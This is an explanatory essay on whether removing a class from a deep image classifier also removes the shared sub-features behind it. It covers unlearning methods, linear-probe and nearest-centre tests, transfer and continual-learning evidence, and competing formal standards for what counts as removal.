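# Whether removing a class from a deep network also removes the features it shares with other classes

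## How a classifier turns features into a class label, and how a class is removed

An image classifier is a program, today usually a deep neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label, such as cat, truck or airplane, from a fixed list. Its owners sometimes want to remove a label. Online shops discontinue product categories and statistical agencies retire industry codes, and Peng, Gunamardi and colleagues (2026), in *OSR*, give both as reasons for removing a class from a working classifier. In face recognition, a class can be one person, who may withdraw permission to use the photographs used for training. Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer (2020), in *Machine Unlearning*, had such cases in mind. Machine unlearning means removing the influence of some training data from a trained network, and class unlearning does this for a whole class.

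Stopping a network from ever outputting the label "zebra" is easy. But the network identifies zebras from simpler patterns, such as stripes and hooves, and it may use some of those patterns to identify other animals too. Whether removing the label also removes these patterns depends on which part of the network one changes.

### From a picture to a label

A standard classifier has two parts. The feature extractor, written f, consists of all the layers before the last. It turns an input x into a vector f(x), a list of numbers called the features. The head is the last layer, and it turns the features into one score per class:

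scores = W f(x) + b

Here W is a grid of numbers with one row for each class and one column for each feature, and b holds one constant per class. A class's score is the sum of each feature times the matching number in that class's row, plus the class's constant. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Most networks also convert the scores into probabilities with a function named softmax, which keeps their order. In ResNet-18, a common image network, f(x) has 512 entries, so with ten classes the head has only 5,130 of the network's roughly eleven million adjustable numbers.

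A sub-feature is a pattern, such as stripes or a wheel, that the network detects below the level of a class and that several classes may use. It can be a single entry of f(x), be spread over many entries, or sit in an earlier layer. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, describe the usual picture of image networks, in which the first layers hold fairly general filters (small pattern detectors) that would also work on a quite different set of images, while the last layers are specific to the data set. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, trained a network on images of digits twice from the same random seed, once with the 5s and once without. Some filters differed between the two runs, apparently because they had specialised in 5s, and others were identical. The paper gives examples but no count,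 so it leaves open what proportion of a network's filters is specialised in this way.

A made-up network with three features and three classes illustrates the arithmetic. Suppose a photograph of a zebra has the features stripes = 1, hooves = 1 and wheels = 0, and b = 0.

| Row of W | stripes | hooves | wheels | score for the zebra photograph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zebra | 2 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
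| horse | −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| truck | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 |

The classifier predicts "zebra". The horse row uses both of the zebra's sub-features, hooves as evidence for a horse and stripes as evidence against one.

### Ways to remove a class

The crudest way to remove a class is to delete its row from the head. Without the zebra row, the photograph above has two scores left, 1 and −1, so the prediction becomes "horse". The features are still 1, 1, 0. Golatkar and colleagues call this "hiding", and Baumhauer and colleagues call it naive unlearning. Baumhauer and colleagues also propose a more careful method, linear filtration, which multiplies W by a second matrix so that pictures of the removed class get a natural-looking spread of scores over the remaining classes. Peng and colleagues leave W unchanged and adjust the probabilities the network outputs. All of these methods leave f unchanged.

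Most other methods train the network further, which can change f. The mildest continues training on only the remaining classes. *Deep Unlearn* (2024), a benchmark of removal methods, lists this as a classical baseline, along with random labels and gradient ascent.

Random labelling gives each picture of the removed class a wrong label drawn at random and trains on that. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, write the quantity to minimise as

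(average loss on the removed class, with random wrong labels) + λ × (average loss on the remaining classes, with their true labels)

where the loss is a number that grows as the network puts less probability on the label it is given, and λ sets how much weight the remaining classes get. SalUn, from Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, uses the same scheme but updates only selected weights. It measures how strongly the loss on the removed class responds to a small change in each weight, updates the more responsive half by default, and freezes the rest.

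NegGrad (negative gradient) reverses ordinary training by changing the weights at each step to raise the loss on the removed class's pictures. Golatkar and colleagues, who used it as a baseline, describe its aim as damaging the features that predict the class. NegGrad+ adds ordinary training on the remaining classes. In *Deep Unlearning*, Kodge, Saha and Roy (2023) attribute the accuracy it keeps on those classes to this added training.

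*Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) uses SCRUB, a form of distillation, in which one network (the student) trains on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student starts as an exact copy of the original network, which serves as the teacher. It then learns to match the teacher's output probabilities on the remaining classes and to move away from them on the removed class. These two aims interfere with each other, so training alternates between passes over the removed class and passes over the rest, then finishes with extra passes over the rest to repair any damage.

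*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) includes two further methods in its comparisons. UNSIR generates noise images that maximise the loss for the removed class, trains the network on them together with some remaining data, and then repairs the network by training it on remaining data alone. The paper calls the other method SVD, after the matrix decomposition it uses. Without any training, SVD estimates which directions in the network's activations distinguish the removed class and suppresses them in the weights.

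Finally, one can discard the network and train a new one from scratch on the remaining classes. Kurmanji and colleagues note that the removed examples have no influence on the new network's weights. Most papers treat retraining as the gold standard, but it takes a lot of compute, so the other methods were developed to avoid it.

### What the output measures record

Studies in this literature tend to use the same few data sets and networks. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and frog. CIFAR-100 has 60,000 pictures in 100 narrower classes, and Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes with 500 training pictures each. The usual networks are ResNet-18, the deeper ResNet-50 and ViT-S/16. The ResNets are convolutional, which means they slide small filters across the picture. ViT-S/16 is a small vision transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches and relates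 them to one another. Gao and colleagues train their ResNets from scratch but start the transformer from weights already trained on ImageNet, the large collection from which Tiny-ImageNet comes. Even a "retrained" transformer therefore starts with features learned from pictures that may include the removed class.

Researchers usually judge a removal by accuracy on the removed class, which should fall to zero, and accuracy on the remaining classes, which should not change. Fan and colleagues report "unlearning accuracy", which is one minus the accuracy on the removed class, so higher is better. A network that no longer predicts the removed class has achieved output forgetting, regardless of what its features contain.

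Deleting a row always passes this test, without any change to f. The network can't predict a class that has no score, so its accuracy on the removed class is exactly zero. If the network used to label a picture from a remaining class correctly, the right class had the highest score, and it still does after the deletion. Accuracy on the remaining classes therefore cannot fall, and it rises a little if the network used to mistake some of their pictures for the removed class.

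Golatkar and colleagues deleted the row from a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The network's error was then 100% on the removed class's training pictures and 0% on those of the remaining classes, the same as for a model retrained without that class. Its test error was 21.0%, against 21.1% for the retrained model. The two networks are nearly the same by these measures, although only the first has a feature extractor trained on the removed class.

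The methods that train further do about as well. Gao and colleagues removed each CIFAR-10 class in turn from a ResNet-18 and averaged the test accuracies. They also ran the methods with f frozen, so that only the head could change:

| Network | Accuracy on the removed class (%) | Accuracy on the remaining classes (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 93.98 | 93.98 |
| Retrained model | 0.00 | 94.74 |
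| Random labels | 0.00 | 92.93 |
| SalUn | 0.00 | 93.19 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.00 | 92.85 |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 91.37 |
| Random labels, head only | 0.00 | 93.39 |
| NegGrad+, head only | 0.00 | 93.08 |

The head-only versions keep the original network's features, and they score slightly better than the versions in which the whole network could change. Accuracy on the removed class doesn't always fall to zero. Head-only SCRUB left it at 5% for a CIFAR-100 class, and training the whole network further on only the remaining CIFAR-10 classes left it at 47.67%. But when it does fall to zero, we can't infer anything about f from that.

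### Two ways to test the features

To find out about f one has to bypass the head. The commonest tool is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio introduced as a kind of thermometer for the layers of a network. It is a new linear classifier, with its own weights, that takes a layer's features as input and is trained without altering the network underneath. For a removed class the procedure goes like this:

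1. Freeze every layer of f and set the old head aside.
2. Run the full training set through f, pictures of the removed class included, and record the features.
3. Train a new head on those features with the true labels, again including the removed class.
4. Run test pictures of the removed class through f and the new head, and report the percentage it labels correctly.

In the third step, the researcher trains the probe to recognise the removed class from labelled examples. A high score shows that a flat boundary in feature space can separate the class from the others, but not that the network still recognises the class by itself or that the features came from training on that class. In Alain and Bengio's experiments on handwritten digits, probes on an untrained network reduced the error from 8% to 2% using only random filters. A probe score therefore needs a baseline, and Habbati and colleagues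 use two reference networks, one retrained and one untrained.

The nearest-centre test needs no training. It freezes f, averages the feature vectors of each class to get its centre, and assigns each test picture to the class whose centre is closest. The result is again the percentage of the removed class's test pictures that are assigned to the correct class. Gao and colleagues compute centres for all classes in this way. Ha, Park and Yoon (2025) showed in *Unlearning's Blind Spots* that a handful of pictures of the removed class can replace its full training set. Habbati and colleagues use five pictures and call this version prototype recovery.

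The few-picture version amounts to writing a new row for the head. Call the centre p. The squared distance from f(x) to p is

‖f(x)‖² − 2 p·f(x) + ‖p‖²

The first term is the same for every class, so the closest centre is the one with the largest value of 2 p·f(x) − ‖p‖². This has the same form as the classifier's usual score, with 2p as the row of W and −‖p‖² as the constant. Ha and colleagues use this to restore the removed class. They compute p from a few pictures, blend the resulting row with the one the removal method left, and keep the rest of the head unchanged.

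The nearest-centre test is stricter than the probe in one way. A probe can learn to weight some features heavily and ignore others, but distance to a centre counts them all equally, so the class has to form a reasonably tight cluster. Like the probe, the test needs labelled pictures of the removed class. On an intact network, the choice of test hardly matters. For Gao and colleagues' original ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the head, the probe and the nearest-centre test all scored within a tenth of a percentage point of 94%.

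Golatkar and colleagues worried that a system that no longer predicts "9" may still contain information about 9s that it "just suppresses" in the output. This raises two questions about a network that has been changed so that it never predicts one of its classes but stays about as accurate on the rest. Does its feature extractor still compute the sub-features it used to distinguish the removed class? And can someone with labelled examples still identify that class from f(x) more easily than from the features of a retrained model?

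## The argument that the features outlast the label

The argument that a network keeps the features of a removed class has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A network recognises a class from sub-features. For a zebra these might be stripes and the shape of a horse.
2. Many sub-features serve several classes.
3. What sets a class apart is a combination of sub-features, each of which other classes may also have.
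4. Removal methods act on the output. They stop the network from giving the label, and they can do so without changing the sub-features.
5. So the sub-features are still there after the removal, and anyone with labelled pictures can find the combination that picks out the class.

The fourth premise is clearly true of methods that leave the feature extractor f alone, such as deleting a row from the head. It is less certain for methods that train the whole network. Random labelling and NegGrad compute their loss from the network's output, so changing the head can be enough to achieve their objective, but the training may also change f. The SVD method is an exception because it edits the weights directly. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, a paper on generative AI, treats removing information from a model and keeping it out of the model's outputs as separate goals.

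The first three premises also support a stronger claim, that the shared sub-features will remain however the class is removed. If the other classes need those sub-features, even a model retrained from scratch without any images of zebras will learn them.

### Where the premises come from

The idea that a network represents a thing as a combination of shared parts is older than deep image classifiers. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts this with a local representation, in which each thing has its own unit (an artificial neuron), so deleting the zebra unit would remove zebras. In a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Each unit stands for a set of things, and the network represents one thing by activating units whose sets have only that thing in common. If one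 unit responds to striped animals and another to horse-shaped ones, the network can represent a zebra by activating both, without a unit reserved for zebras.

Each connection in a distributed network helps to store many patterns, so no single place holds a particular one. The network re-creates a pattern when it gets a suitable cue, and Hinton and colleagues saw no sharp line between remembering something and plausibly reconstructing it. A change meant for one item also spreads to similar ones, a point Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* makes too. In Hinton and colleagues' example, a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions becomes more likely to predict that gorillas do too. All this describes what distributed networks can do, but it doesn't establish that a trained image classifier works this way.

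Recognising a class from its parts alone later became a practical method. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, studied how a program can recognise classes when it has no training pictures of them. The program learns to detect attributes from pictures of other classes. A person then describes each new class by its attributes, and the program picks the class whose description best fits the picture. The data set they released, *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009), has 30,475 pictures of 50 kinds of animal, with a value for each animal on each of 85 attributes.

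This result comes close to supporting the argument about removal, since it shows that a program can identify an animal from a combination of attributes it learned from other animals. But Lampert and colleagues trained their detectors specifically to recognize those attributes. An ordinary classifier is trained only on class labels, and whether it learns to detect stripes depends on whether stripes help it predict those labels.

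In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues measured how well features learned for some classes work for others. They randomly split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each. They then copied the first few layers of the A network, froze them, and trained new layers on top to recognise the B classes. As a control, they did the same with layers copied from the B network.

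The first two layers of the A network worked almost as well for the B classes as the B network's own. Copying more layers lowered accuracy, and with seven copied it was about 8 percentage points below the 62.5% of the network trained entirely on B. Only the last layer is new in that case, so the experiment amounts to a linear probe on a feature extractor that was not trained on any of the 500 B classes, and it still classifies more than half of the pictures correctly.

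Only part of the loss comes from features being specific to the A classes. Accuracy also fell in the control, which copied the middle layers of the B network and retrained the rest on B, because neighbouring layers had adapted to each other in ways that the new layers couldn't relearn. Breaking up these adapted layers causes most of the loss at layers 3 to 5, while specialisation causes most of it at layers 6 and 7, which are closest to the features that a probe usually reads.

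A random split leaves many classes with close relatives in the other half. ImageNet has 13 kinds of cat, from the tabby to the cheetah, so each half has six or seven on average. When Yosinski and colleagues put man-made things in one half and natural things in the other, the loss in accuracy at the last copied layer rose from 8 points to 25. Even then, the copied layers did better than random filters, which gave accuracy near chance from the third layer on. If this carries over to class removal, more of a class should survive retraining when the remaining classes closely resemble it. Removing one class of 1,000 usually leaves more of its relatives in the training data than either of these splits did.

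Transfer experiments show that features can be reused, but not what they detect. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied individual neurons in InceptionV1, an image network trained on ImageNet, and the weights between them. They call a set of features linked by weights a circuit. One circuit detects a car from windows at the top of an image patch and wheels at the bottom. Another detects a dog's head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. Curve detectors in an early layer feed later detectors for circles and spirals, so one early feature can contribute to many later ones.

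Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in several other networks, including some trained on pictures of places. This fits the bolder claim that a retrained model would learn many of the same features again. But they describe their general claims as speculative and their evidence that features recur across networks as anecdotal. They also acknowledge that other researchers doubt whether networks use meaningful parts at all, and suspect that networks rely mostly on texture and other local patterns.

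The argument needs classes to share sub-features, but some of what they found shows only that classes can share neurons. One neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have no visible pattern in common. In the layer after the car detector, the network spreads its car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs, presumably because this takes fewer neurons. Deleting those neurons would harm the recognition of both dogs and cars. But dogs have no wheels, so a network trained without cars or other vehicles could have the same dog detectors and no car feature.

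### A zebra in three features

A small example shows how much a feature's survival depends on the other classes. Suppose there are four animals and three features, and each animal either has a feature (1) or lacks it (0). The last column is the score from a linear probe for zebras, with weights of 1 for stripes, 1 for horse shape and 0 for cat shape.

| Animal | stripes | horse shape | cat shape | probe score |
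| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zebra | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| horse | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| tiger | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| house cat | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With a threshold of 1.5, the probe accepts every zebra and nothing else.

A new network trained only on horses, tigers and house cats has to learn stripes, because tigers and house cats differ in nothing else. It also has to learn at least one of the shapes, to tell horses from house cats. If it learns both shapes, a zebra's features are (1, 1, 0), as before, and the same probe finds every zebra, even though the network itself can only classify the animal as a horse, a tiger or a house cat.

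The network might instead learn cat shape as its only shape feature and treat every animal without it as a horse. The probe then needs different weights, 1 for stripes and −1 for cat shape. The zebra scores 1, the horse and the tiger score 0, and the house cat scores −1, so a threshold of 0.5 again separates the zebra from the others.

If the training data also leaves out tigers, the network has to distinguish only horses from house cats. Shape is enough for that, so the network doesn't need to learn stripes. If it doesn't learn them, a zebra gets the features (0, 1, 0), the same as a horse, and both score 1 on the original probe. Neither different weights nor a more complicated classifier could separate them, because identical features get identical scores. The network saw no zebras in either case, so removing the tigers is what took the probe from perfect to useless.

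In a real network, a filter learned for fences, or even an untrained one, may respond slightly to stripes, so the network's representation of a zebra would rarely match that of a horse exactly. The example shows which sub-features the remaining classes require, but a network may well compute others too.

The example also works only if a linear probe can pick out the removed class. Hinton and colleagues described combinations that no linear probe can pick out. Suppose the removed class had contained both zebras and house cats. For any linear probe on these features, the zebra's score plus the house cat's equals the horse's plus the tiger's, because the two pairs have the same features in total. If the zebra and the house cat both pass the threshold, the horse or the tiger must pass it too. No linear probe can therefore recover the class, even though all the sub-features are present, but a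 nonlinear classifier could. Hinton and colleagues also described a binding problem, in which separate units can record which properties are present without recording which belong together. A brown horse beside a striped awning could activate the units for both stripes and horse shape.

### Features that only the removed class used

If tigers are removed along with zebras, a network retrained from scratch on horses and house cats does not need a stripe detector to tell them apart, but a network that first learned all four animals already has one. If training continues on only horses and house cats, the stripe feature is zero on every picture and contributes nothing to the scores, so the loss does not directly change the detector. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, could still wear the detector away, as could changes in earlier layers.

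The argument is strong for sub-features that the remaining classes still need. For sub-features that only the removed class used, it shows only that nothing forces the network to lose them. Whether they stay depends on what the further training happens to change.

Research on continual learning, in which a network learns tasks one after another, shows how quickly a network can lose such features. In *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* (2023), Hess, Verwimp and colleagues divided a set of ImageNet pictures into 20 tasks of five classes each. They trained a network on 19 of them in turn, without going back to earlier pictures. For each of the first nine tasks, they also trained a second network on the same series with that task left out. They then compared linear probes on the two networks to see what the first had retained from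 the omitted task.

Just after the first network had trained on the task, its probe led by 12 to 23 percentage points. By the end of the series the lead was between 0.1 and 2.3 points, too small for Hess and colleagues to be sure it was real. The other tasks therefore also taught almost everything that survived. They taught a good deal, since for the five classes held out of the series, the probe ended about 25 points above its score on a network with random weights.

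This supports the first half of the lesson about shared features and complicates the second. The features specific to one task disappeared even though nobody was trying to remove them. But each new task brought classes that the network couldn't yet recognise, so its weights had to change a lot. After a class is removed, the network already recognises the remaining classes, so further training on them has much less to change. After such training, Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network still recognised almost half of the removed class's pictures.

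Yosinski and colleagues also found that training on the A classes had a lasting effect when they let the copied layers change during training on the B classes. After 450,000 steps, these networks were still 1.6 points more accurate on average than networks trained on B from the start, and training on B for twice as long didn't produce the same gain. Because what lasted from A improved accuracy on B, it was useful for both sets of classes, so the result doesn't show that features useful only for A survived.

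### Rebuilding what was removed

The same reasoning applies to any system that can combine the things it knows. Suppose a model knows two facts, A and B, which together imply C. Deleting C achieves little if the model can work it out again. To keep C out, one has to do one of the following:

- remove A or B, and lose everything else that depended on it;
- weaken the model's ability to draw inferences in general, which would ruin it for most uses;
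- teach it an exception that blocks only the step from A and B to C.

Only the exception would leave the rest of the model intact. But training tends to favour simple functions, and an exception makes the function more complicated. The exception is therefore likely to be shallow enough for a reworded question or a little further training to bypass or undo it.

In the zebra example, A is stripes, B is horse shape and C is the zebra. Removing stripes would also make tigers look like house cats, which is the cost of removing a shared feature. An exception is possible, at least on paper. A late layer could replace the stripe feature with

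stripes × (1 − horse shape)

For a zebra, this product is 1 × 0 = 0, so its features become identical to a horse's. For a tiger it is 1 × 1 = 1, so the tiger keeps its stripes. The other two animals have no stripes, so they don't change. This removes the zebra from the last layer without changing the other classes' features, so the recombination argument doesn't prove that a class can't be removed from f(x). But the network computes this product from an earlier layer where stripes and horse shape are both intact, and a probe on that layer would still find the zebra.

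The argument matters most for knowledge with both good and bad uses. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) single out this dual-use knowledge in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, where they argue that unlearning can't be a complete solution for AI safety. Writing secure software, for instance, requires understanding the weaknesses that attackers exploit, so it is hard to see how a model could lose all skill at attack and stay good at defence.

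The best reply is that much of what people want to remove isn't connected to other knowledge in this way. A private person's telephone number can't be worked out from general knowledge, so a model that has lost the number can't recover it. Even in biology, the dangerous part may be a small body of detail that can't be worked out from the rest of the field. I find this convincing for isolated facts and less so for broad skills, and image classes seem to fall in between. The transfer losses of 8 and 25 points suggest that most classes have a lot in common with others, though how much depends on which other classes are present.

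Another difference between language models and image classifiers is that a language model may draw the inference from A and B by itself, while a classifier without a zebra row never does. Someone has to supply the combination, either through labelled pictures for a probe or through a description like those of Lampert and colleagues. With enough labelled zebras, that person could train a zebra detector without the old network, so the leftover features only provide a head start.

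### Composite skills and separable parts

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, measured how large such a head start can be on an artificial task. The input is a string of zeros and ones that begins with a few control bits, each of which refers to a fixed set of later bits. No two sets overlap. In an atomic task, one control bit is on, and the network must say whether its set contains an odd or even number of ones. In a composite task, several control bits are on, and the network must answer for all their sets combined.

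With four sets of four bits, the full composite task covers 16 bits. Networks with two hidden layers learned it in 27 of 40 runs when trained on a mixture of the four atomic tasks and the composite one. When trained on the composite task alone, they failed in all 40 runs to learn it within two billion examples. The total is odd exactly when an odd number of the four sets have an odd count, so the mixture probably helps because a network with the atomic answers has to combine only four values instead of 16.

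By the same logic, a network that lost the composite skill but kept the atomic ones should relearn it quickly, although Michaud and colleagues didn't test this. They call the task fairly contrived and leave open whether real tasks depend so strongly on their parts. Recognising zebras surely doesn't, since networks routinely learn single classes from pictures and labels.

The researchers tried to remove a skill whose parts were separate from those of the skill they wanted to keep. They trained networks on two families of tasks, each with three atomic tasks and their composite, and tried to keep only the first composite. They measured how much deleting each neuron changed the loss on that task, deleted the least important neurons first, then trained the network briefly to repair it. Even after they had deleted as many neurons as they could while preserving the first composite skill, a little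 training often brought back some of the second. The result varied with the random seed, and in some networks the unwanted skill was gone.

The two families used different bits, so a shared sub-feature in the input can't explain why the unwanted skill survived. Some neurons mattered to tasks in both families, much as InceptionV1 stores its car feature in neurons that also detect dogs. Features can therefore outlast a removal because their neurons are also used for other tasks, a reason the five-step argument leaves out.

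Adding pressure changed the outcome. Before pruning, Michaud and colleagues trained the network for 10,000 more steps on the wanted composite task, minimising

(loss on the wanted task) + λ × (sum over all neurons of ‖θ‖)

where ‖θ‖ is the length of the vector of weights belonging to one neuron, and λ was 0.001. The second term puts a price on every neuron, so those that the wanted task doesn't need shrink towards zero. After this, they couldn't recover the unwanted composite skill at any level of pruning. The skill had stayed when nothing pushed it out, and it went when something did.

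Their results on larger networks were less complete. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, they tried to keep only the ability to predict Python code. After enough repair training, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least relevant to Python, so their method found no separate group of Python neurons. They note that a more sophisticated way of choosing neurons might work better. Their experiment on handwritten digits comes closest to class removal, because it aimed to preserve accuracy only on even digits. It measured how small a network could become while staying 97% accurate on them, but didn't test whether the network could still recognise odd digits.

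## Three standards for saying that a class has been removed

Suppose a network no longer predicts "zebra" but still detects stripes and horse shapes. Researchers disagree about whether it has lost the class. Some look only at its predictions, some compare it with a model retrained without zebras, and some check whether a new classifier could still recognise zebras from the network's features.

### The network stops predicting the class

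Output forgetting makes most sense for a closed service, where users send in a picture and get back a label. If the label is never "zebra", they can't use the service to find zebras, whatever the feature extractor f computes. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set out this view for language models before replying to it. On this view, the main risk in many deployments is exposure, so it may be enough that nobody can get the unwanted content out of the system. *SoK* (2025), a survey of removal methods for language models, adds the practical point that true removal often means changing all of a model's parameters, which is hard to do at scale and can make the model less useful. Even then, it is hard to guarantee that nothing is left.

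Yoon and colleagues accept that controlling the output is often sufficient when that is the only goal, but they worry that the control tends to fail, because rewording or translating a question often brings the content back. This worry applies less to a classifier. A language model can express the same fact in many ways, but a classifier can only output labels from a fixed list, and no change to the picture can bring back a label that has no row in the head. If the row is still there and training has only lowered the label's score, an unusual picture might still raise it.

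A closed service may reveal more than its labels, though. Baumhauer and colleagues trained 100 small networks on all of CIFAR-10 and another 100 without the airplanes. They deleted the airplane row from each of the first 100, then trained a separate classifier to tell from the nine remaining scores which kind of network produced them. For pictures of airplanes, the classifier was right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they used their linear filtration instead of simple deletion, it was right about 57% of the time. *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning* (2025) describes an attack with the same aim that needs neither the training data nor the original network's parameters, only one model trained on public data without the class. So a network's scores can reveal that it was trained on airplanes even when its accuracy figures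 are perfect.

Baumhauer and colleagues therefore propose a stricter output standard, which they call weak unlearning. The network's scores, over all the pictures it might receive, must have the same distribution as those of a retrained model. They also point out that a company could train a new network without the class, use it to answer every query, and keep the old network in the same package. The outputs would meet the standard even though the company had deleted nothing, so the standard works only if the company acts in good faith.

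Even an honest company can nearly meet this standard without changing the features. *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning* (2024) introduces "head distillation", which freezes f and trains the head to copy the original network's scores with the removed class masked out. The method does very well on all the output-based measures in the paper.

Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, reserve "unlearning" for methods that change a model's parameters, which excludes output filters. This distinction is odd for classifiers, because deleting the zebra row counts as unlearning but blanking out the zebra score with a filter does not, even though both give the same predictions from the same features.

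### The network matches a retrained model

Retraining a network without the removed data can separate what that data taught it from what it learned elsewhere. Yoon and colleagues argue that removal should preserve any ability the retrained model has, and that keeping an ability the retrained model lacks shows that the removed data still has an influence. By this reasoning, a network from which zebras are removed should keep its stripe detector if it would have learned it from tigers anyway. Otherwise the detector should go, even if it no longer affects any prediction.

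Their main example is a company that trains a model on mathematical solutions it had no right to use and later has to remove them. Making the model refuse those problems isn't enough if it is still better at mathematics in general because it was trained on the solutions.

The usual formal definition borrows from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much any one person's data can affect a result. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give a version with these ingredients:

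- D is the full training set and S is the part to remove, so D∖S is what remains.
- A is the training method, so A(D) is the original network and A(D∖S) is a retrained model.
- U is the removal method, which turns the original network into U(A(D), S, D).

U is an (ε, δ)-unlearning method if, for every set R of possible networks,

Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] + δ

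Under this standard, removal and retraining must produce any given kind of network about equally often. The two probabilities may differ by at most a factor of e^ε plus a small allowance δ. Suppose that 20% of retrained models have a stripe detector, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.01. Then about 17% to 23% of the networks that the removal method produces must have one too. If ε and δ are both zero, the probabilities must be equal, which Marino and colleagues call exact unlearning.

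The definition uses probabilities because training twice with different random seeds gives different weights, so there is no single retrained model to match. Baumhauer and colleagues explain that it is too weak to require only a network that someone could have obtained without the removed data, because anyone could in principle guess any set of weights, so every network would meet the requirement.

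The definition can apply to the network's weights or only to its outputs. Weak unlearning is the exact version for outputs. Matching the weights is much stricter, because f is part of the network. If the weights match in distribution, so does anything calculated from f, including the accuracy of a linear probe. If probes on retrained models typically recognise 70% of zebras, a probe on a properly altered network should too. A score of zero would suggest that the removal had gone too far.

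Nobody can check the definition directly on a large network because comparing the two distributions would take too much computation. Marino and colleagues note that researchers instead compare accuracies or try to detect whether particular examples were in the training set. The reference is also not entirely fixed. *ESC*, by Lee, Park and colleagues, cites earlier findings that retrained models vary with the training settings and that different data sets can lead to similar weights.

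### Untraining and unlearning

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that the word "unlearning" is used for two different goals. Training reduces the error on a particular set of examples, while learning means doing well on new examples of the same kind. By analogy, they use "untraining" to mean undoing the effect of particular examples, and "unlearning" to mean removing the whole concept that the examples illustrate.

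Suppose a data set D has 1,000 pictures of zebras and someone asks for three of them, the set S, to be removed. Untraining should give a network like A(D∖S), the one that training algorithm A produces from D without those three pictures. That network will recognise zebras about as well as before, including those in the three pictures. Unlearning zebras, with the same three pictures as examples, should give a network like A(D∖S_full), which is trained without any zebra pictures because S_full contains every training example of the concept.

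The difference matters when the person requesting the removal can supply only some of the examples. If S contains all of them, S and S_full are the same set and, as Triantafillou and colleagues note, the two goals coincide. When a whole class is removed, S normally does contain all of them, because the label identifies every picture in the class.

The label may not identify every picture that shows the class, however. A picture labelled "lion" may have a zebra in the background, and a network that starts from pretrained weights may already have been trained on pictures of zebras. Strictly, S_full includes those pictures too.

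Even complete unlearning in this sense doesn't require the network to lose the zebra's sub-features. It only has to do no better on zebras than a model that never trained on them, and such a model may well have learned stripes from tigers. The definition also applies only when one can say which training examples teach the concept. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude general abilities such as edge detection, which a network can learn from almost any picture. Many sub-features fall between these two cases. One could retrain without any striped object, but that would remove much more than zebras.

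### No new classifier can recognise the class

Lee and colleagues introduced knowledge deletion because they think comparison with a retrained model overlooks what people want when they ask for removal. People expect that the model can no longer use their information and that nobody can extract it. If the model can still do the same thing using what it learned from others, people will not think it has forgotten anything. Lee and colleagues therefore train a linear probe on the features and aim for the lowest possible accuracy on the removed class. When detecting whether someone's data was in the training set, they still use the retrained model as the reference.

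*Forgotten but Recognizable* (Cai, Kim and Joo, 2026) gives the example of a company that turns photographs of faces into feature vectors and supplies them to customers. A person asks to be deleted, and the company complies. But a customer who has some photographs of that person can still get the features and train a new classifier to recognise them. Retraining the company's network doesn't prevent this, because a good face network gives different people different features even when it has never seen them before. In one of the paper's experiments, a probe recognised the deleted person in nearly 99% of pictures with or without retraining, though that retraining changed only the head.

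Cai and colleagues define two levels of protection. Both assume that the customer receives features z, has true labels for the training pictures, including those of the removed classes, and tests the result on new pictures. The removed classes are unrecognisable to a family of probes, such as all linear ones, if every probe φ trained in this way satisfies

Pr[φ(z) = y | y is a removed class] ≤ γ

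where y is the true label and γ is a chosen tolerance. The training condition matters, since a useless classifier that calls every picture a zebra would recognise 100% of zebras.

The removed classes are undetectable if a classifier trained only to tell them from the remaining classes does no better than chance:

|AUC − 1/2| ≤ γ

The AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random picture from a removed class higher than a random picture from a remaining class. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 1/2.

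A deleted class can still be detectable even when a probe can't recognise it. Suppose the company disguises each picture of the deleted person as one of 99 other people, chosen at random, but the disguise is slightly off. Each of the 99 has far more real pictures than disguised ones, so a probe is most accurate when it always names the apparent person, which means it never recognises the deleted one. A detector may still be able to pick out the disguised pictures because their features are unusual. ERASE, Cai and colleagues' own method for editing features, left classes unrecognisable but detectable in this way on CIFAR-100, and they needed a second version to fix the problem.

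For knowledge deletion, they require only that a linear probe cannot recognise the class, although they also test other classifiers. Whether a network meets the "no new classifier" standard therefore always depends on the choice of classifiers, data and tolerance.

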